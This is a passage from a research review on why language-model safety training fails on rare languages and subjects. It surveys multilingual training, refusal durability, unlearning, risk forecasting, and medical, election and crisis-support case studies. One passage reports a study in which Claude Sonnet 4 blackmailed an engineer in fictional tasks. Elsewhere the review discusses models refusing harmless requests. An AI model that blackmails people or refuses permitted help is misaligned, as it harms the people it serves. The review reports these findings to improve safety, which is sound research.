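| Llama 3.1 8B | 15.9% → 2.0% | 4.5% → 5.3% | 84.0% → 68.5% |
| Olmo 3 7B | 21.5% → 2.9% | 2.7% → 19.8% | 83.0% → 76.2% |

Olmo's unsafe answers fell by 18.6 percentage points, but this gain is less impressive because its refusals of harmless requests rose by 17.1 points. The other three models improved overall, and Llama did so with hardly any extra refusals. Every model got worse at mathematics. The researchers suggest that the ordinary instructions they mixed in were partly to blame. If so, better instructions might reduce the loss.

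The over-refusal figures are probably too high, because some of the refusals counted as mistakes were reasonable. Safety experts who spoke the languages checked the prompts and agreed with 91% of the harmful labels but only 65% of the harmless ones.

Models also became safer in languages absent from this training, by nearly as much as in the languages it included. This is the most important result for rare languages, because it suggests that developers may not need examples in every language as long as the training covers a varied set. Culturally varied data also seems to help. A model trained on 386,000 culturally adapted samples in nine languages did better outside English than models trained on translated English data, and its gains carried over to languages it had not trained on (Lemofouet et al.).

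Requests about local topics expose some failures that translated requests miss. With the wording held fixed, models in *How I Aligned Your Model* failed about equally often on local and generic versions of a request, but not always on the same requests. Of the harmful behaviours that got through in either version, only 40 to 45% got through in both. The training combined local and translated examples, so the results don't show how much the local examples contributed.

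Templates multiply the languages and details, but the kinds of request in the 1.8 million prompts still come from 2,500 English originals. If none of those is about sabotaging someone's hobby, the prompts don't cover the sourdough case in any of the 44 languages.

*Layer-wise Swapping for Generalizable Multilingual Safety* (Shin and Hwang, 2026) describes a method that needs no new examples or further training. It moves layers from a model safety-trained in English into a version adapted to a low-resource language. The combined models gave fewer harmful answers on MultiJail and performed about as well on general tests. The method could help a group whose open model became less safe when they adapted it to their own language, but it can't supply knowledge of local harms that the English model never had.

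### Varied answers instead of stock refusals

The examples also differ in what they teach the model to write. Models often open their refusals with the same few words, as the first section described. Zhang and colleagues argue in *When Safety Becomes An Outlier* that models learn these stock refusals easily but also lose them easily.

Their fixed-refusal diagnostic tests this by training a model on harmful instructions mixed with ordinary ones, with three different kinds of target for the harmful instructions:

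- the same refusal every time
- the same fluent but unrelated sentence every time
- a safe response written for that particular request

They then measured how closely the model's replies matched the targets on the training prompts and on unseen harmful prompts. The fixed refusal and the unrelated sentence both reached a near-perfect match within about 100 training steps. The individual responses matched much less closely, partly because a model can write a good answer without reproducing the target's exact words.

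The model gave an irrelevant sentence to new harmful prompts about as readily as a refusal, so the trigger carried over even when the answer had nothing to do with harm. Training the model to give more thoughtful answers may therefore not extend the trigger to more subjects. The new prompts came from the same collection as the training prompts, so the experiment doesn't show how far the trigger reaches. Researchers could test this by giving the model progressively rarer harmful requests and counting how often the irrelevant sentence appears. They wouldn't need a judge model, because the sentence is easy to recognise.

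Zhang and colleagues do have good evidence that varied answers last longer. They wrote training targets by asking a model to explain how and why each request was harmful. After safety training, they trained the models on 10,000 more ordinary instructions and compared the share of harmful answers on AdvBench, a set of direct harmful requests:

| Model | Fixed refusals: at first | Fixed refusals: after more training | Explanations: at first | Explanations: after more training |
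|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 49.3% | 74.8% | 28.8% | 58.7% |
| Mistral 7B | 23.9% | 86.5% | 10.5% | 70.1% |
| Llama 3 8B | 41.9% | 79.8% | 35.1% | 60.6% |

Explanations were better than fixed refusals in every case, and on Llama they caused about as much over-refusal. But all the models ended up giving harmful answers most of the time, so varied answers reduce the damage from later training without preventing it. AdvBench has little to do with rarity, and we don't yet know whether rare subjects lose their protection sooner than common ones.

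### Judging the answer instead of the request

Refusal training requires the model to decide whether a request is harmful, but a request about a rare subject may contain no familiar sign of harm. The safe-completion training that OpenAI used for GPT-5 rewards the model for a safe and helpful answer, so the model could succeed by noticing that its own draft would help someone do damage. OpenAI's earlier model o3 shows why this might matter. It answered a neutrally worded technical question but refused a more suspiciously worded request for the same information.

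Yuan and colleagues compared two models similar to o4-mini that differed only in their safety training. They also compared GPT-5 with o3, which also differ in architecture, training data and general ability. They used about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT and sorted them by the user's apparent intent.

In the controlled comparison, the new training produced safer answers than refusal training on dual-use prompts, which could serve either a legitimate or a harmful purpose. The two were about equally safe on other prompts, except that the new training was slightly less safe on openly malicious requests about illicit behaviour. GPT-5 was safer than o3 by 9 percentage points on dual-use prompts and 10 points on malicious ones, but its other improvements probably explain part of the difference.

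Failures also became less severe. On 620 prompts related to biological risks, graders rated 14.7% of GPT-5's unsafe answers as moderately or highly harmful, compared with 42.7% of o3's. A model that gives a vague answer when it fails is useful on rare inputs, where failures are harder to foresee.

However, Yuan and colleagues didn't report results by language or by how common a topic is, and prompts from ordinary ChatGPT use will mostly be about common subjects. The method also still requires the model to recognize danger, but in the answer instead of the prompt. The model and the reward model that trained it can only identify an answer about a village savings club as dangerous if they have learned how the fraud works.

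### Teaching the policy and the reasons behind it

A written rule can cover cases that no example mentions. A rule against helping people damage others' property applies to sourdough starters, provided the model makes the connection. OpenAI introduced a way to teach such rules, called deliberative alignment, in December 2024, and Yuan and colleagues describe how its supervised stage works:

1. The developer adds the relevant policy to a request and tells a reasoning model to consult it before answering.
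2. A judge model with access to the policy removes unsafe answers.
3. The developer trains the model on the original request *without* the policy, using the saved reasoning and answer as the target.

The model therefore has to recall the policy by itself. OpenAI reported that this carried over to languages absent from the safety training. Reasoning plausibly helps because a model can reason about a Swahili request in English, as Sarvam-30B did with Indian languages.

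A result for safety classifiers, which check requests for another model, suggests the same. *Unlocking LLM Safeguards for Low-Resource Languages via Reasoning and Alignment* (2025) compares a classifier trained on examples alone with one that also learned to reason. Both scored 96.9 in English, but in Bengali the first scored 69.3 and the second 89.5. If these are F1 scores, which would fit the numbers exactly, the first caught 53 of 100 harmful Bengali requests and the second caught 81. However, all 100 requests were harmful, so a classifier that flagged every request would have scored 100.

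Reasoning doesn't guarantee a safe answer, and better reasoning helps safety only if the model has learned what to reason about. *ACTR* (2026) describes models that reason safely about a request in another language and then give a final answer that doesn't follow from the reasoning. In *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained models on 20,480 mathematics problems with long worked reasoning. The models also got better at coding and science but became less safe, and their reasoning sometimes led them to answer a harmful request. Training on the same problems without the long reasoning reduced safety much less.

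The best test of whether training on reasons generalizes further than training on examples alone comes from Anthropic. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Sonnet 4 fictional tasks in which it could reach its goal by doing something unethical, such as blackmailing an engineer, and it did so 22% of the time. Training it on about 10,000 very similar scenarios in which the assistant behaved well only reduced the rate to 15%. When the assistant in the training examples also explained its ethical reasons, the rate fell to about 3%.

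Examples that looked nothing like the test gave an even more useful result. In these, a *user* faced an ethical dilemma and the assistant gave careful advice. Training on three million tokens of this advice worked as well as training on 85 million tokens of scenarios that resembled the test, and the resulting model also behaved better on a broader assessment. Extending safe behaviour to rare inputs requires this kind of generalization. The quality of the answers mattered a great deal, since skipping a final rewrite that brought them closer to Anthropic's principles raised the rate of misbehaviour from about 1% to 19%.

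The comparison doesn't fully isolate the effect of giving reasons, because the instructions that led the assistant to explain itself probably improved its answers in other ways too. In addition, the tests were about an agent's own conduct, not about refusing requests on obscure subjects.

Kutasov and colleagues suggest that when safety training includes too few examples of a situation, the model falls back on behaviour it learned in pretraining. As evidence, they found that Sonnet 4 misbehaved more when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. If they are right, low safety-data coverage is most dangerous where the pretraining text contains bad behaviour. For example, a model without safety training on either subject might respond sensibly to a request about sourdough, which most people discuss in good faith, but do worse on a subject that people mainly discuss in order to cheat.

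Newer work tries to teach models to apply principles in general. *Alignment with Reflect-Reasoning* (2026) trains models to reason about principles given in the prompt, so that they can apply ones that were not part of training. The models committed fewer serious violations of these new principles, including in finance and medicine, which the training did not cover. This would help a developer who can write a rule for a rare case but can't collect examples of it, though it would help with an unforeseen case only if a broader principle happened to cover it.

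### Safety during pretraining

Pretraining text covers far more of the long tail than any set of safety examples can. If safety lessons were part of that text, the model could learn about an obscure fraud and why it is wrong at the same time. Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Pretraining*, built a corpus in this way:

1. A classifier sorts web pages into safe and unsafe.
2. A language model rewrites unsafe pages to give the content a safer context.
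3. Some of the harmful material becomes conversations in which an assistant refuses and explains the moral reasons.
4. A special marker labels harmful passages, so that the model learns to predict when text is becoming harmful. When the model is in use, the developer can discard continuations that make the marker likely.

On standard safety tests, the share of harmful requests that succeeded fell from 38.8% to 8.4%, with no loss on general tasks. The tests did not separate common harms from rare ones, so an advantage on rare ones is reasonable to expect but untested. It also depends on the classifier in the first step, which may be worse at recognising harm in rare languages and subjects.

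In *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026) used the same materials to study timing. They trained 1.7-billion-parameter models on 600 billion tokens. They started each model on safe text only and added the rewritten pages and refusals at the start, after 20% of the tokens, after 60%, or never.

With ordinary text generation, the base models were safest when the safety material was introduced after 20% or 60% of training. The model trained only on safe text was the least safe. Removing harmful content makes harmful concepts rare, and a model trained on few examples of a harm is unlikely to recognise it. This suggests that filtering the training data can create the gaps in safe behaviour that developers want to close.

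Introducing the safety material early had other advantages. Probes separated safe from harmful text better in those models, and using the marker to discard harmful continuations worked best in them. The model that got the safety material from the start also scored 12.7% on TriviaQA, a test of factual knowledge, compared with 6.0% for the model that got only safe text. Rewriting a harmful page keeps facts that deleting it would lose. Models with an early start refused harmless requests slightly less often in ordinary use, but slightly more often when the developer used the marker to discard text.

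Models that started later also saw less safety material in total, so timing and quantity changed together. But the safest models were not those that saw the most safety material. Quantity alone therefore can't explain the results. The models were also very small by current standards.

The main drawback is that the developer has to pretrain the model again. A compromise that takes less compute is to add documents between pretraining and the later safety training. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained models on synthetic documents that discuss the principles a model should follow. Two models given identical safety examples could then adopt different values, depending on which principles the documents had described. Since a few examples fit many possible rules, the documents seem to help the model learn the intended one. Kutasov and colleagues similarly reduced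 the rate of blackmail from 65% to 19% with documents about Claude's principles and stories about well-behaved AI systems. These texts did not need to mention blackmail.

### Removing the knowledge

If a model doesn't know how to do something dangerous, it matters less whether it refuses. Unlearning methods train a model to stop producing certain facts while still training it on others, so that it doesn't forget everything. Frequency has the opposite effect here, because common concepts are harder to unlearn than rare ones.

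Krishnan and colleagues trained small models on biographies of 10,000 invented people, some of which appeared ten times as often as the rest. They then trained the models to stop answering questions about certain people. Accuracy on those questions fell below 20% for both the common and the rare group. But when given the start of a biography to continue, the models still completed facts about common people about 20 percentage points more accurately than facts about rare people. The training had suppressed answers about common people without fully removing the facts. The gap between accuracy on questions and accuracy on completions grew with model size.

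The same pattern appeared with real facts in OLMo 7B. For a similar loss of general ability, the model retained frequently mentioned facts, such as well-known capitals, better than rarely mentioned ones. Even when the model stopped stating a common fact, it could still recognise the right answer as true almost as well as before.

Training the small models to say "I don't know" about the chosen people was an exception. Krishnan and colleagues found that these models still completed at least 98% of the biographical facts correctly, for common and rare people alike. Training a model to claim ignorance is therefore a poor way to remove dangerous knowledge, whatever its frequency. It also makes the model say something untrue, whereas a knowledge refusal should be truthful.

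These results make unlearning look promising for obscure hazards, but a developer has to list the facts to remove, and the obscure ones are the easiest to miss. The experiments also used short, separate facts, whereas a dangerous skill usually combines many pieces of knowledge, most of them common and useful. Even with these simpler facts, unlearning reduced the models' accuracy on questions about unrelated people by 25%.

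### Choosing between the methods

If an existing model fails in a rare language, the fix with the best direct evidence is to add training examples in a varied set of languages, provided the developer also measures over-refusal and general ability. For rare topics, teaching the model the reasons for safe behaviour looks more promising than listing every case, although the evidence comes from unusual situations rather than rare concepts. Kutasov and colleagues found that teaching principles together with examples worked best.

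| Method | Evidence on rare inputs | Costs and risks |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold correction | Direct: more refusals in low-resource languages | Needs access to activations; can miss harm or block harmless requests |
| English-only training | Direct but mixed: large gains in 11 other European languages, with gaps in the larger model | Small models may answer in the wrong language |
| More languages and local topics | Direct: gains even in languages absent from the training | Worse mathematics; more over-refusal in some models; kinds of harm still limited by the original examples |
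| Varied answers | Indirect: safety lasts longer on common harms | Much of the safety still disappears after further training |
| Safe completions | Indirect: safer on dual-use requests, and less severe failures | The model must still understand why an answer is dangerous |
| Policies and reasons | Partly direct: better results in new languages and unfamiliar situations | Good explanations take work; safe reasoning can precede an unsafe answer |
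| Safety during pretraining | Indirect: broad coverage, but tests only on standard harms | New pretraining; poor results if harmful text is simply removed |
| Unlearning | Direct for facts: rare ones are easier to remove | Damages other knowledge; misses whatever is not on the list |

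## How to judge the risk from rare inputs with severe consequences

None of these repairs removes every failure, so a developer still has to decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable. That depends on how often people send each kind of request, how often the model fails on it, and how much damage a failure does.

### How an average hides the tail

To calculate expected harm, multiply these three quantities for each type of input and add up the results:

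expected harm = Σ *f* × *q* × *s*

Here *f* is the number of requests of one type, *q* is the model's failure rate on them, and *s* is the average severity of a failure. Failures should include refusals of harmless requests, because a refusal in an emergency can also cause harm.

Suppose that 98% of the harmful requests a model receives are of common kinds, and that it refuses 88% of them. The other 2% are rare, and it refuses 44% of those. (Aziz and colleagues found nearly the same two rates for high- and low-resource languages.) The overall harmful refusal rate is

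0.98 × 88% + 0.02 × 44% = 87.1%

The average refusal rate is less than one point below the rate for common requests, even though the model fails on rare requests more than four times as often (56% against 12%). A developer who wants to raise the average therefore has little reason to work on rare requests. Doubling the refusal rate on rare requests from 44% to 88% would add 0.88 points to the average, less than the 0.98 points from raising the rate on common requests from 88% to 89%.

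The ranking can change once severity comes in. Here are the results for a million harmful requests if a failure on a rare request does 20 times as much damage as one on a common request:

| | Requests | Failures | Severity | Expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common | 980,000 | 117,600 | 1 | 117,600 |
| Rare | 20,000 | 11,200 | 20 | 224,000 |

The rare requests are 2% of the total, but they account for 9% of the failures and 66% of the expected harm. The severity ratio of 20 is invented, and real severities are hard to estimate. It is easier to judge whether a rare failure is more than 10.5 times as bad as a common one, the ratio at which the two rows have equal expected harm.

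Rarity alone doesn't make a harm worse. A hateful essay in Swahili is about as bad as the same essay in English. Rare failures tend to be more severe when the subject is dangerous or the user has nobody else to ask. For the worst harms, such as a failure that could kill many people, calculating expected harm means multiplying a tiny probability by a huge number, and nobody knows either well. Reporting such failures separately is better than adding them to a total that also includes less severe errors, such as wrong election dates.

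### What a test without failures proves

Suppose a tester sends 300 harmful requests of one rare kind and the model refuses them all. If its true failure rate is *p*, the chance of this result is (1 − *p*)^300. Setting that chance to 5% gives *p* ≈ 1%, the 95% upper bound. A model that passes this test could therefore still fail on about 10,000 of a million such requests.

Dividing 3 by the number of trials gives almost the same bound. A tester would need about 3,000 trials without a failure to lower the bound to one in a thousand, and about 3 million to lower it to one in a million.

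The calculation assumes independent trials, so sending 30 prompts ten times each doesn't count as 300 independent trials. It also assumes that the judge catches every harmful answer. If the judge misses a fifth of them, the bound rises to about 1.2%.

Above all, the bound applies only to the kind of request tested. If the tester had drawn 300 requests at random from the harmful traffic in the earlier example, only about six would have been rare. Even if the model had refused all six, its failure rate on rare requests could still be as high as 39%.

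### Sampling each rare group separately

Stratified sampling avoids this problem. The tester divides requests into groups, such as combinations of language and subject, and samples each group separately. The tester then weights each group's failure rate by its share of real traffic to get the overall rate.

In the earlier example, with a random sample of 300 requests, the estimated failure rate for rare requests would have a standard error of about 20 percentage points. Testing 150 common and 150 rare requests instead would reduce it to about 4 points, and would raise the standard error of the overall failure rate only from 1.9 to 2.6 points.

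If the aim is to estimate expected harm, the most efficient number of tests for each stratum is proportional to

share of traffic × severity × √(*q*(1 − *q*))

If rare requests have a severity of 20, they should get 38% of the tests, though they make up only 2% of requests. The tester won't know the failure rates beforehand, so they have to estimate them roughly with a small pilot.

Strong guarantees require more trials when there are many strata. With 50 strata and 300 clean trials in each, a tester who wants to be 95% sure of all the bounds at once has to raise each from 1% to 2.3%. Any list of strata will also leave out rare concepts that nobody thought of, as the estimate of unseen mass suggests. Testers can partly address this by adding a stratum of real requests that lie far from every safety example in an embedding space.

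### Forecasting from a small test to a large deployment

Counting failures discards useful information. When a model refuses a prompt once, its chance of giving a harmful answer may have been 1% or one in a billion. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, use these probabilities to predict failures that a test was too small to show. Their method, developed mostly at Anthropic, has five steps:

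1. Draw test queries from the same source as the queries the model will receive in deployment.
2. For each query, estimate the elicitation probability *p*, which is the chance that the model's answer shows the harmful behaviour. The tester can sample many answers or calculate the probability of one particular harmful answer.
3. Convert each probability to a score, *ψ* = −log(−log *p*).
4. Take the ten highest scores and plot each against the logarithm of the share of queries that score at least as high. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample, gives reasons to expect roughly a straight line.
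5. Fit the line, extend it to a share of 1/*n* for a deployment of *n* queries, and convert the score there back to a probability. This is the forecast for the riskiest query.

The following numbers are invented, and use two measured points instead of ten:

| How rare the query is | Chance of a harmful answer | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.01% | Measured |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.1% | Measured |
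| 1 in 10,000 | 0.56% | Forecast |
| 1 in 100,000 | 2.1% | Forecast |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 5.4% | Forecast |

With natural logarithms, −log *p* is 9.21 in the first row and 6.91 in the second, a quarter less. If *ψ* follows a straight line, −log *p* falls by another quarter with each further row. In a deployment of 100,000 queries, the riskiest query would have about a 2% chance of getting a harmful answer. The thousand riskiest queries together would have roughly a 40% chance of producing at least one, because smaller risks add up.

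Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, with two Claude models and their base versions. They used samples of 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the risk of the riskiest query among 10,000 to 90,000. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when they used 900 queries to forecast for 90,000. It was too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the scores.

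Most of these tests measured the probability of one specific harmful answer. In a smaller test that sampled whole answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku, the method correctly predicted in 75% of cases whether the riskiest query would get a harmful answer more than half the time. A forecast with a tenfold margin of error is imprecise, but it is still more informative than a count of zero failures.

The method assumes that test and deployment queries come from the same distribution, and Jones and colleagues did not study cases where they differ. Rare inputs are a problem even when the distributions match, because a small sample can miss a whole kind of query. Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, describe a model that is likely to comply with one bad prompt in 100 million. A test of a million prompts would probably contain no such prompts, while a deployment of ten billion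 would contain about a hundred. The line would then describe only the other prompts, and the forecast could be far too low.

Schwarzer and Niekum also tried the forecast on real user prompts marked as toxic, measuring the chance that a reply begins with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models they tested. The test sets may have missed some kinds of prompt, or risk may rise faster than a straight line among the rarest prompts.

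One proposal is to train the model so that its riskiest inputs follow the line used for the forecast. In a game where a model had to keep a password secret, this reduced the forecast's squared error by a factor of about 60. However, the training needs examples of the rare kind of input, so it can't help with kinds for which nobody has collected examples.

It makes more sense to forecast each rare language separately. If a company expects a billion requests and 0.05% of them are in Swahili, it needs a forecast for 500,000 Swahili requests, based on a Swahili sample. A trial with 100,000 requests would include only about 50 in Swahili.

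### Medical questions in nine languages

*HealMed* (2026) measures how much models' medical answers worsen in less-resourced languages. It has 1,000 examples in each of nine languages, and two bilingual medical experts checked every translation. The second column below covers multiple-choice questions and tests of logical inference for 14 models. The last column covers free-form answers from ten models. Another model graded these answers from 1 to 5.

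| Language | Accuracy compared with English | Free-form answers scoring below 3 |
|---|---|---|
| English | – | 10.3% |
| Thai | −5.9 points | 22.8% |
| Swahili | −15.4 points | 47.2% |
| Zulu | −28.9 points | 59.7% |

The judge also gave low safety scores to 16.6% of the Swahili answers and 22.5% of the Zulu ones. These averages count every model equally, however widely it is used, though, and eight of the ten models in the free-form test were open. The five commercial models in the first test had much smaller losses, with accuracy only 1.9 to 5.5 points lower in the other three languages than in the six higher-resource ones. In the free-form test, GPT-5.4 scored 4.31 in the higher-resource group and 4.35 in the other. A hospital that uses an open model because it can't afford a commercial one may therefore face a much higher risk than these commercial results suggest.

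Outright refusals were rare. GPT-4o refused six of 400 questions in Swahili, eight in Zulu and none in English, while GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash refused none in any of these languages. Refusing so rarely seems reasonable for models whose answers stay good. *HealMed* reports refusals only for commercial models, so it doesn't show whether the weaker models ever decline medical questions they can't handle.

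### Election questions in Spanish

There is plenty of training text in Spanish, but a rule about postal ballots in one American state is a narrow subject in any language, and it may have changed since the model was trained. In *Chatbots and the Ballot Box*, a report for the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, which studies extremism and disinformation, de la Fuente, Read and Benzoni (2026) asked six models 200 questions about ten states in both English and Spanish. The questions included 150 ordinary ones from voters and 50 that contained a false or misleading claim. The models could search the web.

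| Answers | English | Spanish |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary questions: accurate and complete | 71% | 55% |
| Ordinary questions: outdated or wrong | 12% | 18% |
| Misleading questions: claim refuted | 91% | 89% |

The Spanish answers fell short mostly because they left out information, such as a deadline or a form of identification that the voter could have used. Such an omission can keep someone from voting even when the rest of the answer is correct. On the simple question of whether people in a given state can vote by mail, 77% of the English answers were accurate and complete, compared with 42% of the Spanish ones.

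A test with only the misleading questions would have found almost no language gap. Most of those questions were about well-known controversies that journalists had already investigated. The models did worse on less concrete claims. For example, five of the six models failed to refute a claim about collecting other people's ballots in North Carolina.

Several models can also make the same mistake on a narrow subject. Every model except Gemini gave an outdated Arizona deadline for fixing a ballot signature problem, so asking a second chatbot would probably not have exposed the error. The overall failure rates are likely higher than they would be nationwide, because de la Fuente and colleagues chose the states partly for their recent rule changes. They also asked each question only once, so small differences between models may be due to chance.

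### Crisis support outside the largest countries

If a model fails someone who is thinking about suicide, that person may die. Even in English, models often recognise a crisis without doing everything they should. For *DistressBench* (2026), clinicians and crisis counsellors wrote 718 conversations and specified what a good response to each would include. Across 25 models, models left out at least one necessary step, such as naming the right crisis service, in 35.3% of the conversations where they fully recognised the crisis.

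Elsewhere, the model also has to know which service is available locally. Wroclaw Medical University's *AI in Mental Health Crisis* describes a test in which Polish researchers sent chatbots increasingly alarming messages, and the chatbots' biggest problem was giving the correct emergency number. According to Scienceline (2026), 24 of the 29 chatbots were intended for mental health care, and none responded adequately. *Between Help and Harm* (2025) found that models tested outside the United States commonly gave generic or American contacts.

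Most suicides happen where such errors are likely. *AI and Suicide Prevention* (Saltz and Leibowicz, 2026) cites a World Health Organization figure that 73% occur in low- and middle-income countries. A small country may have only one helpline, as Lebanon does, so someone given a wrong number has no other helpline to call. *Assessing Suicide Risk in Arabic Crisis Helpline Calls* (2026) reports that people in crisis there speak dialects that differ from standard Arabic, and that taboos affect how they talk about suicide. Almost all research on detecting suicide risk with language technology has been in English.

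A model may therefore miss how serious a message is. *LLM-Powered Automatic Translation and Urgency in Crisis Scenarios* (2026) reports that Llama 3.2 labelled one scenario anywhere from "Not Urgent" to "Critical" across 30 languages, while human annotators agreed that its urgency was high. One example from an older model doesn't show how common this is.

Even experts may disagree about what counts as a failure. In *VEILED-SH*, Tan, Chua and colleagues (2026) collected 10,003 prompts that express distress indirectly, many based on sources from Singapore. The same answer could match one reference policy but not another. A reply that is good in a counselling chat may be poor on a search page, so a developer should measure failure rates separately for each service.

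None of these studies shows how often current chatbots fail a suicidal person in a language such as Zulu. But one part of the problem is simple to fix. The product can look up helpline numbers by country in a directory that people keep current, instead of relying on the model's memory.

### Choosing a default for unfamiliar requests

The simplest policy is to make the model cautious whenever a language or subject is unfamiliar. To see when this is worthwhile, suppose an answer has a probability *p* of causing harm *L* and otherwise brings a benefit *B*. Answering is better than declining if

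*p* × *L* < (1 − *p*) × *B*

If *p* is 1% for familiar requests, answering is worthwhile when the possible harm is less than 99 times the benefit. If *p* rises to 5% for unfamiliar requests, the limit falls to 19 times. Unfamiliarity changes the decision only when the harm is between 19 and 99 times the benefit. Below that range the model should answer both kinds of request, and above it the model should decline both. Declining every unfamiliar request would lose many useful answers whose worst consequences would be minor.

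In *IndicSafe*, Pattnayak and Chowdhuri (2026) found that some models refused too many harmless prompts in low-resource scripts, while others missed unsafe output.

A developer can add a separate classifier without changing the model and can update it quickly when a new problem appears. But the classifier may fail on the same inputs as the model. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026) reports that classifiers now cover 17 or even 119 languages, with training data that depends substantially on machine translations from English. If a model fails on 56% of harmful requests in some language and the classifier misses 30%, about 17% get through both when their errors are independent, but 30% get through if the model also fails on every request the classifier misses.

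The classifier can also raise false alarms. Suppose one request in 1,000 is harmful, and the classifier catches 90% of these while flagging 1% of harmless ones. In a million requests, it would raise 900 correct alarms and 9,990 false ones. If it flags 5% of harmless requests in a rare language and the other rates stay the same, fewer than 2% of its alarms in that language will be correct.

A person can ask users questions and notice a misunderstanding, but referring users to one requires trained staff who speak their language and are available at any hour. At ten minutes each, checking the 10,890 alarms in the first example would take 1,815 hours. *AI and Suicide Prevention* says that, to its authors' knowledge, no company transferred users at risk of self-harm directly to human support as of early 2026. OpenAI says the helplines ChatGPT recommends are independent services that OpenAI doesn't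 monitor. *Human-in-the-Loop Suicide Risk Detection and Clinical Escalation* tested a chatbot with human follow-up, but its participants were English-speaking Americans with jobs and health insurance, who probably had better access to care than many people elsewhere.

A developer can also limit the languages its model supports. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) describes a persistent gap between the languages that deployed models serve and those that safety research covers, and a limit would close that gap at once. But users would lose answers that may be good, and some would switch to a language they know less well and describe a symptom or a crisis less accurately. A language limit also wouldn't reduce the risk from rare subjects, such as a new voting deadline in Arizona.

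An important objection to all these restrictions is that they deny help to the people models already serve worst. If a Zulu speaker has no doctor nearby, losing a useful medical answer harms them more than it would harm someone who can easily see a doctor. In the formula, *B* is larger, so the model should accept more risk before declining. A refusal can also do harm directly. Saltz and Leibowicz argue that cutting off a conversation may amount to abandoning someone in a crisis. The review *AI chatbots and youth suicide risk* cites a study in which only 4% of replies to suicide-related questions contained evidence-based prevention content, and suggests that chatbots may have become too cautious. The British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) found that people who looked up political issues with a chatbot learned about as much as those who used a search engine.

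But wrong answers harm the same people, who may be the least able to check them. Someone without a doctor has nobody to notice a wrong dose. This is a good reason to be careful with doses, but it doesn't justify refusing to explain how to clean a small cut. The best models in *HealMed* also had small performance gaps between languages, which shows that not every model is unreliable in a rare language.

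By default, the model should answer most unfamiliar requests and be stricter only where an error could cause serious or irreversible harm. In those cases it should still give general information it handles reliably, say what it doesn't know, and direct the user to a local service. The developer should measure failure rates for these requests in each language and decide in advance what rate is low enough to lift the restriction.
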